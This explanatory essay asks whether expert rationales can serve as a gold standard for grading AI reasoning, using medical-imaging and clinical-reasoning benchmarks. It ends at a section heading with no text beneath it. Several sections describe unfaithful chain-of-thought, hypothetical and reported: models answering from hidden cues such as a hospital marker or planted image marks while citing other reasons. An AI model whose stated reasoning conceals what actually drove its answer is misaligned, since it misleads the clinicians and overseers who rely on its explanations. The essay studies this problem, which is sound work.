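# Can human expert rationales serve as a gold standard for judging AI reasoning?

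## What is being judged when AI reasoning is judged

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It answers a question by making such predictions one after another. A vision-language model works the same way but also takes pictures as input. People use these systems to check facts, read medical images and get advice, and they often want to know how a system arrived at an answer before they rely on it. Researchers therefore have the systems give reasons along with answers, and they then need a way to grade those reasons.

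One common solution is to collect reasons from people, often experts, for the same cases and score the system by how closely its reasons match. In *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, Brandl and Eberle (2024) treat human rationales as "the ground truth for explaining a decision". In *What Human Rationales Tell Us about Machine Explanations*, Sen, Samory and colleagues explain that researchers had long used human labels as the ground truth for a model's predictions, so human reasons looked like the natural ground truth for its explanations. They find this assumption intuitive in many cases but warn that it may not hold.

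### What a rationale looks like

A rationale is the reasons someone gives for an answer, and the "someone" can be a person or a model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, illustrates the main forms with a single fact-checking case. The claim is that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA, and the evidence is a short passage about the riots and about Los Angeles County. The evidence supports the claim. Rationales for that verdict could look like this:

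| Form | Rationale |
|---|---|
| Highlighted words | "Rodney King riots" in both claim and evidence; "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim, paired with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence |
| Free text | The riots happened in Los Angeles County, which has more residents than any other US county, so the claim holds. |
| Numbered steps | 1. The riots happened in Los Angeles County. 2. No US county has more residents. 3. So the claim is true. |

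A chain-of-thought is the reasoning text a language model writes before its answer, usually as a series of steps. Sun notes that researchers introduced it mainly to get better answers, and its use as an explanation is a separate matter. Given an input $x$, the model first generates the reasoning text, $r \sim p(r \mid x)$, and then generates the answer from both, $\hat{y} \sim p(\hat{y} \mid x, r)$. Because the text comes first, it can influence the answer, which an explanation written afterwards cannot do. But the answer also depends directly on $x$, so something in the input can affect the answer without appearing in the text.

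Expert rationales can look much like a chain-of-thought. For *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026), 501 radiologists and radiology trainees in 71 countries produced 103,592 rationales for 50,312 chest X-rays. Each participant talked through an image while tracing the relevant regions with a cursor, then corrected the transcript. The median rationale has 117 words and took 5.3 minutes. The researchers gave participants a framework listing the key components of clinical reasoning, so the form of the rationales isn't wholly the participants' own. Sharma and colleagues present the collection as a record of the cognitive processes that ordinary radiology reports leave out. This claim about what the radiologists were thinking is considerably stronger than a claim that the texts contain good reasons.

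### Three questions about one X-ray

Suppose a vision-language model receives a chest X-ray and answers "pneumonia". Its chain-of-thought cites a hazy shadow low in the right lung, as a radiologist would. But a marker in the corner of the image led the model to its answer. The marker shows which hospital took the X-ray, and in the training data that hospital had far more pneumonia than the others.

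This example is made up, but researchers have documented the shortcut it relies on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained image-recognition networks on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where the pneumonia rate was 34.2%, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where it was 1.2%. These networks output probabilities and write no reasons. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Ranking X-rays only by hospital scored 0.861. The network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

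Zech and colleagues tested whether the gap in pneumonia rates was responsible by building training sets that differed only in that gap. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two familiar sources and 0.732 on Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the familiar sources but only 0.641 on Indiana. The network therefore relied on the gap more when it was larger. A separate network, trained to identify the hospital, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from these two sources, and heatmaps showed that it had learned to detect a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image. This doesn't establish that the pneumonia networks used the token, since most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) found a similar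 problem in systems for detecting COVID-19, which looked accurate until they were tested in new hospitals.

A judge could ask whether the imagined model's answer is right. This is a question about the patient, and later events can help to settle it. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* counted a case as pneumonia only if a radiologist had read the X-ray that way, the patient had received antibiotics, a later scan showed improvement, and the patient was recovering at a follow-up visit. None of these checks requires reading the model's rationale. If the patient does have pneumonia, the model's answer is right regardless of the marker.

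A right answer is weak evidence of how a model reached it. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested a range of systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One medical language model received only the question text and scored 55.3%, better than two of the five systems that also received the image. On the subset of questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, mostly because it tended to answer "yes".

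The judge could also ask whether the stated reasons support the answer. This is validity, and it depends on whether the shadow is there and whether such a shadow is evidence of pneumonia, regardless of who offers the argument or what caused the answer. (Logicians use the word more strictly, for arguments whose conclusion must be true if the premises are, but medical reasons rarely force a conclusion.) The shadow does support the diagnosis, though perhaps less than a layperson would think. *Accuracy of Lung Ultrasonography versus Chest Radiography* cites a comparison of X-rays with computed tomography (CT), a more detailed scan, in 3,423 emergency patients. When the X-ray report noted an opacity or pneumonia, the CT scan confirmed it only 26.9% of the time. These patients all had both scans, so the figure may not apply to everyone who gets a chest X-ray, but it suggests that a standard reason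 can still leave a lot of doubt.

Finally, the judge could ask whether those reasons produced the answer. This is a question of faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reports what led to the answer. The imagined model's explanation is unfaithful because the model would still have answered "pneumonia" if the shadow were removed and the marker left in place. A judge might discover this by changing the image, but not by reading the rationale more carefully. When Lotfinia and colleagues swapped in an X-ray with the opposite label for the finding in question, four systems that did use the image kept about half of their correct answers.

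Current models also leave visual cues out of their reasoning. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, about the colour of polygons and added marks to the image that pointed to a wrong option. Across 50 scenes that the model had answered correctly without the marks, it chose the marked wrong option in 44 when they were added, and in 40 its chain-of-thought never mentioned them. This resembles the X-ray case, except that the researchers planted the cue and so knew what to look for.

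Validity and faithfulness are different, but they are easy to mix up because both concern the relation between reasons and an answer. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for solving the task. The shadow is a decent reason to diagnose pneumonia, but it played no part in this model's diagnosis.

### Why being convincing is a fourth thing

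Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) is the standard reference for separating it from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg took both terms from earlier work and criticized many researchers for measuring one while making claims about the other. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how the model made the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge will take the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

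Plausibility depends on the audience, so it doesn't reduce to any of the other three questions. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as being convincing regardless of whether the model was correct or the explanation faithful. Plausibility can also differ from validity, because people accept bad arguments and reject good ones they can't follow. Researchers often measure plausibility as agreement with human rationales, which Sun describes as a proxy.

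Some variations on the X-ray example show how the four can combine:

| What moved the model | What it cites | Is the answer right? | Do the reasons support it? | Did the reasons produce it? | Would a radiologist find them convincing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker | Shadow | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shadow | Shadow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shadow, which has another cause | Shadow | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
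| Marker | Marker | Yes | Barely | Yes | No |

A radiologist who compares rationales with her own would give the same score to the model that used the shadow and the model that used the marker but cited the shadow, because the two texts are identical. She would give a low score to the model that cites the marker, even though its explanation is accurate and would give a hospital information it badly needs. The explanation is still a poor argument for the diagnosis, since at the rates in Zech and colleagues, knowing that an X-ray came from Mount Sinai puts the chance of pneumonia at about a third. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, makes the general point that when an explanation looks odd, a person can't tell whether the explanation or the model is faulty.

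There is some evidence, though, that plausible explanations tend to be faithful in practice. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation across models between plausibility and a measure of faithfulness based on intervening inside the model. The sample was small, as the paper acknowledges, and the plausibility ratings came from the language model GPT-4o, not people. A correlation across models is also weak evidence that any particular explanation is faithful.

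Brandl and Eberle got a different result when they asked four models which words in English film reviews supported their verdict on whether a review was positive. For three of the models, the chosen words agreed moderately with the words people had highlighted (0.53 to 0.60 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Words selected by a method that traces the answer back through the model's computations showed little or no agreement with people. Brandl and Eberle then masked each set of words, and the model's confidence in its answer fell by about the same amount for every set. On this test, the sets differed widely in their agreement with people but showed no clear difference in faithfulness. This is also somewhat encouraging for human rationales, since the words people picked mattered to the models about as much as the words the models picked.

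### What makes something a gold standard

A gold standard is a reference that evaluators treat as correct and score other outputs against. In medicine, researchers evaluate a new test by giving patients both the new test and a reference test. They calculate the new test's sensitivity (the share of people with the disease who test positive) and specificity (the share of people without the disease who test negative). *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reserves "gold standard" for a reference with 100% sensitivity and specificity. *What is gold standard and what is ground truth?* (Cardoso, Pereira and colleagues, 2014) uses the term for the best test available, even if it is imperfect. Perfect references are rare, according to *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests* (White, Langendam and colleagues).

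Even on the looser definition, the reference has to be better than the test it judges. The method counts every disagreement as an error by the new test, so it marks correct results as wrong when the reference is mistaken. *Addressing the need for economic modelling* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case involving pneumonia caused by the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. Doctors often diagnose it by growing bacteria from blood or sputum, and researchers had used such cultures to judge a newer urine test. A statistical analysis of 27 studies estimated that the urine test was more sensitive than the cultures, so some of its apparent false alarms were presumably infections the cultures had missed.

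A reference also has to measure the right thing. CT is often called the gold standard for detecting pneumonia, and in the comparison of 3,423 patients, X-rays showed only 43.5% of the lung opacities visible on CT. So CT can correct a diagnosis made from an X-ray alone, but it can't show what led the radiologist to that diagnosis.

Judging AI reasoning can mean asking whether the answer is right, whether the reasons support it (validity), or whether those reasons produced it (faithfulness). Experts have an established role as a reference for the first question. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues describe how medical researchers sometimes let a panel of experts decide who has a disease when no adequate test exists. But this uses the experts' verdicts, whereas a rationale also gives reasons. Those reasons may make a better argument than the model's, in which case the rationale could be a reference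 for validity. Using it as a reference for faithfulness looks harder. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't supply the correct answers for such a test, because anyone who knew what had led the model to its answer wouldn't need the explanation. An expert's rationale is, at best, a report of what led the expert to an answer, and even that report may be inaccurate.

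## What agreement with an expert would have to prove

Suppose a model's chain-of-thought closely matches an expert's rationale for the same case. It is tempting to conclude that the model reasons well, in the sense that it reached its answer from considerations that really do support it. Getting from the match to this conclusion takes several assumptions:

1. The expert's rationale reports what moved the expert.
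2. What moved the expert is a good basis for the answer.
3. Other good routes to the answer are absent, or the scoring credits them too.
4. The model's text reports what moved the model.

The first two premises together imply that the rationale states a good basis for the answer. The model's text matches the rationale, so the text also states a good basis. Premise 4 then lets us infer a fact about the model from this fact about its text.

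Premise 3 isn't needed when the match is close, but it matters a lot when the match is poor. A model that reached the right diagnosis from a different, equally good sign would get a low score, and without premise 3 nobody could tell this apart from bad reasoning. Rankings also depend on premise 3 because they treat every lower score as worse reasoning.

Most people who use such scores want to know something narrower than whether the model reasons well, and they can drop some of the premises:

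| What the judge wants to know | Premises the judge must accept |
|---|---|
| Is the answer right? | None, if the judge can check the answer against the facts |
| Do the model's reasons support the answer? (validity) | 2, reworded to cover what the expert wrote; also 3, if low scores count against the model |
| Did those reasons produce the answer? (faithfulness) | 4, which is the very thing in question |
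| Did the model reach its answer from good reasons? | 1, 2 and 4; also 3, if low scores count against the model |

Premise 2 is about what led the expert to the answer. Someone who only cares about validity can replace the first two premises, as in the second row, with the single claim that the written reasons are a good basis for the answer. A radiologist may have settled on pneumonia because the referral note mentioned a fever, and then written only about a shadow in the lung. If the shadow is there, her rationale is still a decent argument to compare others with.

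Faithfulness is harder to establish, because premise 4 states that the model's text is faithful, and a benchmark (a standard set of test cases with a scoring rule) can't assume this and then report it as a finding. If there were only one way to get these cases right, and the model kept getting them right, then a text describing that way would probably be accurate. But this argument needs a much stronger claim than premise 3, because it has to rule out bad methods as well as other good ones. In the X-ray example, relying on the hospital marker is a bad method that often gives the right answer. An expert's rationale can't rule this out, so researchers would have to change the image or intervene on the model.

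### Having a reason and acting on it

Premises 1 and 4 depend on a distinction that philosophers have mostly drawn for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates normative reasons, which favour an action, from motivating reasons, which are the reasons someone acts on. A finance minister might tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason for the tax. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Reducing child obesity is just as good a reason for her tax, but it isn't why she introduced it.

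The entry adds a third category for reasons that explain an action without favouring or motivating it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She hasn't, so his belief explains the murder, but her infidelity can't. Similarly, a radiologist who mistakes a fold of skin for a shadow in the lung, and cites the shadow, has accurately reported what she took into account. Premise 1 holds for her rationale, at least in the sense that matters here, but premise 2 fails.

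The best-known argument that motivating reasons must be causes comes from "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", a 1963 essay that the philosopher Donald Davidson reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson was replying to the view, held by many philosophers at the time, that a reason explains an action by making sense of it, for example by placing it in a pattern of rules and purposes, and not by causing it. He argued that someone can have a good reason to do something, and do it, but for a different reason. In his example, a driver approaching a turn raises his arm. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that raising his arm is how to do it, so he has a reason to raise it, but he might have been waving to a friend instead. Davidson thought that when we say the driver raised his arm because he had a reason to signal, the ordinary notion of cause gives "because" its force.

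Davidson took a reason to be a pair of mental states, a belief and a favourable attitude such as a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a minority view today, and most philosophers now think that people act on facts, or on what they take to be facts. Both sides can still accept the example of the driver, because their dispute is about what sort of thing a reason is. The example implies that a rationale listing good reasons, even ones the expert had in mind at the time, doesn't establish which of them the expert acted on.

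A diagnosis is closer to a belief than to an action, and philosophers have a parallel debate about beliefs. *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines basing as the relation between a belief and a reason for which someone holds it. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, uses it to separate justified beliefs from merely justifiable ones. A person with a merely justifiable belief has good enough reasons for it but doesn't base the belief on them. If a model can be said to believe anything, the imagined model's "pneumonia" is like this, because the shadow would justify the answer but the model based it on the marker.

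Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a belief to be based on a reason, and their answers affect how easy premise 1 is to satisfy. On causal theories, the reason has to produce or sustain the belief in the right way. That qualification excludes cases like Alvin Plantinga's example of someone who is so rattled by suddenly seeing Sylvia that he drops his tea, scalds his leg and comes to believe that his leg hurts. Seeing Sylvia helped to cause the belief, but it isn't his reason for it. Kevin McCain's causal theory handles such cases by counting only direct causes. Roughly, a reason is a direct cause if intervening to change it, while holding fixed everything else that affects the belief, would change the belief, which an experimenter could at least try to test.

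Doxastic theories require much less. The person only has to think that the reason is a good one for the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy, 2017) also lists an account that appeals to what people would say if asked to defend their beliefs. If that account is right, a sincere rationale is close to accurate by definition, and premise 1 needs almost no further support.

Such accounts have an odd consequence. If a cult leader convinces a follower that the follower's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes, then all his other beliefs, including those about the weather, now rest on his belief in God. A more practical problem is that most people want to know something else about an AI system. A hospital wants to know what the system will answer when the shadow is absent and the marker is present, and a theory on which the system's own account determines what its answer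 is based on can't help with that. Causal theories are more useful for this purpose, whatever their merits as accounts of human belief.

Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, applies the idea to language models. He argues that evaluators should look for a coherent explanation, an accurate one, and a proper basing relation between the explanation and what the model does. In his experiments, models chose settings for a compiler (software that translates programs into machine instructions) and for training a machine-learning system. Where the relevant causes were hard to observe, the models' choices often worked while their explanations were wrong, a gap of 31 percentage points. Where the causes were easy to observe, the gap was 30 points in the other direction. The 95% confidence interval for the total difference runs from 33 to 91 points, so its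 size is very uncertain. The experiments compare the explanations with how the software behaved, so they test whether the stated reasons were true more than whether those reasons led to the model's choices. Still, a model that often succeeds while giving the wrong explanation is either lucky or relying on something the explanation leaves out.

### Why a flawed model's explanation should look wrong

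Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided gold labels to test faithfulness, because people need explanations of a model's wrong predictions as much as of its right ones. Labels reflect what people think the model should have done. The same reasoning applies when a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. An explanation that cites the hospital marker should look wrong to a radiologist, because that is how she learns of the problem.

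The table below separates a sound model, which relies on a good basis for its answer, from a flawed one, which relies on a poor basis:

| | Plausible explanation | Implausible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound model** | The explanation may well be faithful, and the expert is right to be reassured. | The explanation is unfaithful, or the model used a good route that the expert doesn't know. |
| **Flawed model** | The explanation hides the flaw, or the expert has the same flaw. | The explanation may be faithful, and the expert gets a warning. |

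Scoring by agreement with experts gives high marks to everything in the left column, including the flawed models, and low marks to everything in the right column, including the warnings. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) concludes that implausible explanations are the really useful ones. This goes too far, because an explanation made of random words would also be implausible.

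The argument doesn't cover every mistake, since a sound model can still be wrong about an unusual case, and its faithful explanation will look fine. The argument also assumes that the expert can recognize a poor basis. A model trained on experts' diagnoses may have learned their bad habits, which would look like good practice to her.

Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Rethinking AI Explainability and Plausibility*, argue that developers who optimize explanations for plausibility can do harm. When people explain things to each other, a convincing explanation usually comes with a sound conclusion, and users expect the same of AI. That expectation fails if developers make every explanation convincing, including explanations for wrong conclusions. Users who notice will stop trusting the system even when it is right, while others will accept its errors. A doctor who accepts those errors can do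 no better than the system alone.

Some invented numbers make the mechanism clearer. Say that 80% of a model's diagnoses are right, and that its explanations look convincing for 90% of the right ones and 30% of the wrong ones. A doctor who sees a convincing explanation can then be more confident in the diagnosis:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{convincing}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.9}{0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.92$$

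If the developer then tunes the explanations until 95% of them look convincing, whether the diagnosis is right or wrong, the probability that a convincingly explained diagnosis is right falls back to 80%, the same as before the doctor read the explanation. The average plausibility score has risen, but the explanations no longer help the doctor catch errors.

Jin and colleagues also describe a problem with premise 3, the assumption about other good routes. In their study of neurosurgeons grading brain tumours with AI help, the surgeons preferred heatmaps that missed some relevant regions to heatmaps that included extra regions, which they struggled to interpret. A heatmap only shows where to look, so the surgeon has to supply the remaining steps, for instance that the highlighted region shows "enhancement" and that enhancement indicates a high-grade tumour. If a model had discovered a real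 connection between tumour grade and tissue outside the tumour, surgeons would have no way to fill in those steps, and the discovery would look like an error. Jin and colleagues recommend richer explanations that follow the way people reason without necessarily repeating what people would say.

They call scoring for plausibility "sometimes harmful, and always ineffective". "Always ineffective" seems too strong, because they go on to propose using plausibility as a stand-in for a human reader and checking whether low plausibility goes along with wrong decisions or hidden biases. Expert rationales would be useful for that check, but it wouldn't establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlighting would help people make better decisions, even though it has nothing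 to do with how the system reached its answers.

### When the expert's psychology doesn't matter

The best defense of expert rationales is that they don't need premise 1. An expert usually writes a rationale to justify a verdict, and other experts can check that justification without knowing what its author was thinking. The radiologist's colleagues can look for the shadow themselves and consult studies on how often such shadows turn out to be pneumonia. If the justification holds up, it can serve as a reference even if the radiologist thought of it after she had made up her mind.

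This reply seems right about validity. A case by the philosopher Keith Lehrer, discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, helps show how far it extends. A lawyer's client appears to have committed seven murders, and everyone assumes that he committed an eighth. The lawyer believes in fortune-telling cards, which indicate that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated line of reasoning that correctly shows this. But he so badly wants the murderer of all eight victims to have been found that the reasoning alone could never have convinced him, and he keeps his belief only because he trusts the cards. Lehrer thought that the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed because it seemed intuitively wrong to him to call a belief justified if it comes solely from the cards.

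A court doesn't need to settle this, because it can check the reasoning for itself, as can someone who wants a good argument about one patient. The lawyer's next client has more at stake, because the lawyer will consult the cards again and this time there may be no sound argument to find. Anyone deciding whether to rely on a radiologist or a model for the next thousand patients faces the same risk as that client.

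Dropping premise 1 also weakens the main reason people treat expert rationales as a gold standard, which is that experts tend to be right. A record of correct diagnoses is evidence for whatever process produced them. If the written reasons weren't part of that process, the record doesn't support them, and somebody has to check them on their merits. A benchmark that relies on the justification reply therefore needs reviewers for its rationales, even if skilled experts wrote them.

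Reviewers can only check what is on the page. If the fever in the referral note decided the radiologist's reading and she left it out, her colleagues may find nothing wrong with her argument, and a model that does mention the fever will get no credit for it. They also can't check a statement such as "I gave the shadow more weight than anything else", because they can judge whether the shadow deserved that weight but can't tell whether she gave it that much. The reply therefore doesn't support presenting rationales as a record of how experts think, as Sharma and colleagues do with *CheXthought*.

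## How benchmarks score models against expert reasoning

To compare a model's reasons with an expert's over thousands of cases, researchers need a way to score each comparison numerically. For highlighted words, they count overlaps between the model's highlights and the expert's. For reasoning steps, they usually have a second language model check whether each expert step appears in the first model's text.

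### Overlap between highlighted words

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) gathers seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that supported an answer, for tasks such as fact-checking and judging whether a film review is positive. Only some of these people were experts. Doctors marked some reports of medical trials, but hired online workers marked many of the film reviews.

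If $E$ is the set of words the person marked and $M$ is the set the model marked, the main scores are:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|M|} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E|}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|E \cap M|}{|E \cup M|}$$

Precision is the share of the model's words that the person also marked, and recall is the share of the person's words that the model also marked. F1 combines the two. Intersection-over-union (IoU) divides the number of words both marked by the number either marked.

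In the invented note "Patchy opacity in the right lung with fever and cough", an expert marks the first six words and a model marks the last eight, so they share four. Precision is 4/8 = 0.50, recall is 4/6 ≈ 0.67, F1 is about 0.57 and IoU is 4/10 = 0.40. DeYoung and colleagues thought requiring an exact match would be too harsh, so they count a marked passage as a match if its IoU with a human passage is above 0.5. The model's passage does not count as a match, although its word-level F1 looks moderate.

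The four shared words are "in the right lung". The model missed the opacity, the main sign of pneumonia in the note, but the formulas give "the" as much weight as "opacity".

These scores also depend on the instructions given to the human annotators. In three of the seven datasets, annotators hadn't marked all the supporting evidence, so a model could lose precision by marking good evidence they had left out. DeYoung and colleagues collected fuller annotations for at least part of those test sets. In another dataset, annotators decided whether one sentence implied a second, contradicted it or did neither. When the answer was "neither", they could highlight words only in the second sentence. A model that compared the two sentences and highlighted words in both would score lower, even though it hadn't been given that rule.

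DeYoung and colleagues treat agreement with people as a measure of plausibility only, and they proposed separate tests for faithfulness. In one of them, they delete the words the model marked and see how far its confidence in the answer falls:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j$$

Here $m(x)_j$ is the probability the model gives its original answer $j$ on the full text $x$, and $x \setminus r$ is the text without the marked words. The formula doesn't use the human markings.

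### Checking the expert's steps one by one

Counting shared words works badly for free text, because two people can give the same reason in different words. In *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025), medical experts graded explanations from twelve models. Five automatic measures of text similarity had correlations of only −0.17 to 0.45 with the experts' grades.

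Many researchers now use step recall instead. They start with a list of the expert's reasoning steps for each case. The model being tested then writes its reasoning and an answer. A judge, which is usually another language model, reads that reasoning and decides for each expert step whether the text covers it. A benchmark's overall score is the average over its cases, and the score for one case is:

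$$\text{step recall} = \frac{\text{number of expert steps that appear in the model's text}}{\text{number of expert steps}}$$

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied this formula to 14,489 diagnostic cases drawn from published case reports, with 897 reserved for testing. One patient with psychosis had received a liver transplant for Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The case report gave a diagnosis of schizophrenia and three reasons for it, each of which ruled out an alternative: a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of an anti-rejection drug, and drug use or another medical condition. LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small model, covered only the first reason, so it scored 1/3, and it gave the wrong diagnosis.

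DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, found the right diagnosis in at least one of ten tries for 48.0% of the test cases, and in a single try for 32.0%. Its step recall was 64.2%. Wu and colleagues calculated recall from a correct try whenever there was one, which probably raises the models' scores a little. But the average also includes the cases, more than half of the total, in which DeepSeek-R1 got all ten tries wrong. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate model, at 64.5% over ten tries, but it has no recall score because OpenAI doesn't release its full reasoning.

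The judges seem to count fairly well. A physician checked 89 of the judge's decisions in *MedCaseReasoning* and upheld 84. Zhou and colleagues tested their judge more thoroughly on MedThink-Bench, a set of 500 medical questions with expert-written steps. Its scores correlated with human graders' scores at 0.68 to 0.87, and the averages were close too. For the top model, the graders averaged 0.759 and the judge 0.769. But the graders were also counting how many of the necessary steps each text covered, so the correlation is good evidence that a machine can do this counting, but not that the count measures good reasoning.

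The same study also supports using expert steps as a reference. When the judge had to work out which steps a question required without one, its correlation with the graders fell to between 0.01 and 0.27, and it gave all twelve models high average scores, between 0.82 and 0.91. But a reference doesn't make a weak judge reliable. Seven fairly capable judges scored one model's explanations between 0.52 and 0.55, while three small ones scored the same explanations between 0.70 and 0.89.

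Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2025) call step recall "completeness" in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases*. Their benchmark, MedR-Bench, has 1,453 cases and adds two scores that don't depend on an expert's steps. Efficiency is the share of the model's steps that contribute something new, and factuality is the share of those useful steps that agree with medical sources found online. In a manual check of 100 cases for each score, the judge was right 98% of the time about efficiency, 99% about factuality and 90% about completeness.

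### Where the reference steps come from

Very little of this reference material records what anyone was thinking during a diagnosis. Wu and colleagues began with 98,994 case reports and kept those containing the word "differential", as in "differential diagnosis", the process of weighing candidate diseases. A language model turned the reports into questions and extracted the stated reasons, and a different model screened the results. Four physicians reviewed 100 cases and judged the steps true to the report and clinically relevant 93% of the time. A reference for validity needs this kind of review. The result is encouraging, although 100 cases is a small sample.

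The physicians could compare the steps with the published report but not with what its authors had thought at the bedside. People who write a case report already know the diagnosis, and they are writing for readers who want to learn from the case. In the transplant case, one reason for ruling out the anti-rejection drug was that the psychosis persisted after the drug's level in the blood had fallen, which the doctors can only have learned as the case went on. Qiu and colleagues, who had GPT-4o summarize the discussion sections of case reports, found a larger gap. Choosing tests is a large part of diagnosis, but they couldn't score completeness for a model's choices because the reports rarely explain why the doctors ordered the tests they did.

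The reasoning steps in MedThink-Bench come directly from physicians. Two annotated each question, and a third decided when they disagreed. The questions came from public datasets that include the answers, so the physicians may have been explaining conclusions they already had. The agreed list of steps also may not match how any one of them would have reasoned alone, though the extra scrutiny probably makes it a better list of arguments.

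*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that medical reasoning benchmarks differ in whether AI models helped write the reference reasoning. *ASCENT* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) splits 1,238 exam questions into stages, such as the patient's history and then the laboratory results, and gives a list of suspected diagnoses and a rationale at each stage. This reduces hindsight, because a model has to respond before it sees the later findings. For 558 of the questions, DeepSeek-R1 wrote the first draft and reviewers with medical training checked it. They left 57.1% of those drafts unedited, so about a quarter of all the questions have reference reasoning that no human changed.

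The drafts may have been good. When a much weaker model drafted the other 680 questions, the annotators made major edits to 97.7% of its drafts. But reviewers can also become less critical when a draft reads well, and the study can't separate these explanations. Choi and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, so its score partly reflects agreement with itself.

### What step recall rewards

Step recall doesn't penalize extra text. Wu and colleagues left precision out on purpose, because a case report may omit good reasons, and a model shouldn't lose marks for including them. This is sensible, but a text that mentions every candidate disease and comments on every test result could score 100%. Across their models, recall correlated with text length at 0.79. This doesn't prove that padding raises recall, since recall also correlated with accuracy at 0.71, and better models may write more because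 they consider more.

In a clearer example from MedR-Bench, only 71.2% of Qwen-QwQ's steps added anything new when models had the full test results, compared with 97.2% for DeepSeek-R1. Qwen-QwQ's factuality was also poor, at 84.0%, yet its completeness of 80.0% was the highest of the three open models. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its wordiness, which let it cover more of the reference steps. Scoring on completeness alone would therefore have ranked the most repetitive of the three models as the best reasoner.

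A short argument can have the opposite problem. Suppose a case file contains both a positive blood culture and a positive urine test for *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, but the case report cites only the culture. A model that argues from the urine test gets no credit, even though its argument is good. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem of other good routes, discussed in the previous section, and say that their score measures adherence to the reasoning patterns of many clinicians, not agreement with "an absolute, single gold standard".

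The formula also gives every step in a case the same weight. In a question from MedThink-Bench, a man a week into a hospital stay develops pneumonia, and the model has to name the likely bacterium. The reference has three steps: the signs point to a bacterial infection, the timing suggests that he caught it in hospital, and the usual cause in patients like him is *Staphylococcus aureus*. The model made the first two points, chose *Streptococcus pneumoniae* and scored 2/3. Zhou and colleagues present this as an advantage over simply marking the answer wrong, and the missing step does show where the model went wrong. But the average hides that information and gives the two easy steps more weight than the one that decided the question.

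This may help explain why MedGemma-27B had the best reasoning score on MedThink-Bench, 0.769, but answered only 38.4% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's o3 answered 69.2% correctly but had a lower reasoning score. Zhou and colleagues suggest that wrong answers can come with partly correct reasoning, that right answers can come from flawed reasoning, and that some models may have seen the questions in training. o3's full reasoning isn't public, so the explanation it displayed may also have left out steps, in which case the ranking partly reflects how much each model writes down.

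*MedCaseReasoning* reports a milder version of the same pattern. MedReason-8B, a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B further trained on machine-written medical reasoning, gave the correct diagnosis in a single try 24.8% of the time, against 16.1% for the original. Its step recall was lower, at 40.7% against 45.1%. Although recall and accuracy tend to rise together, a model can become better at diagnosis while reproducing fewer of the reasoning steps in case reports.

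### Do physicians prefer the texts that score well?

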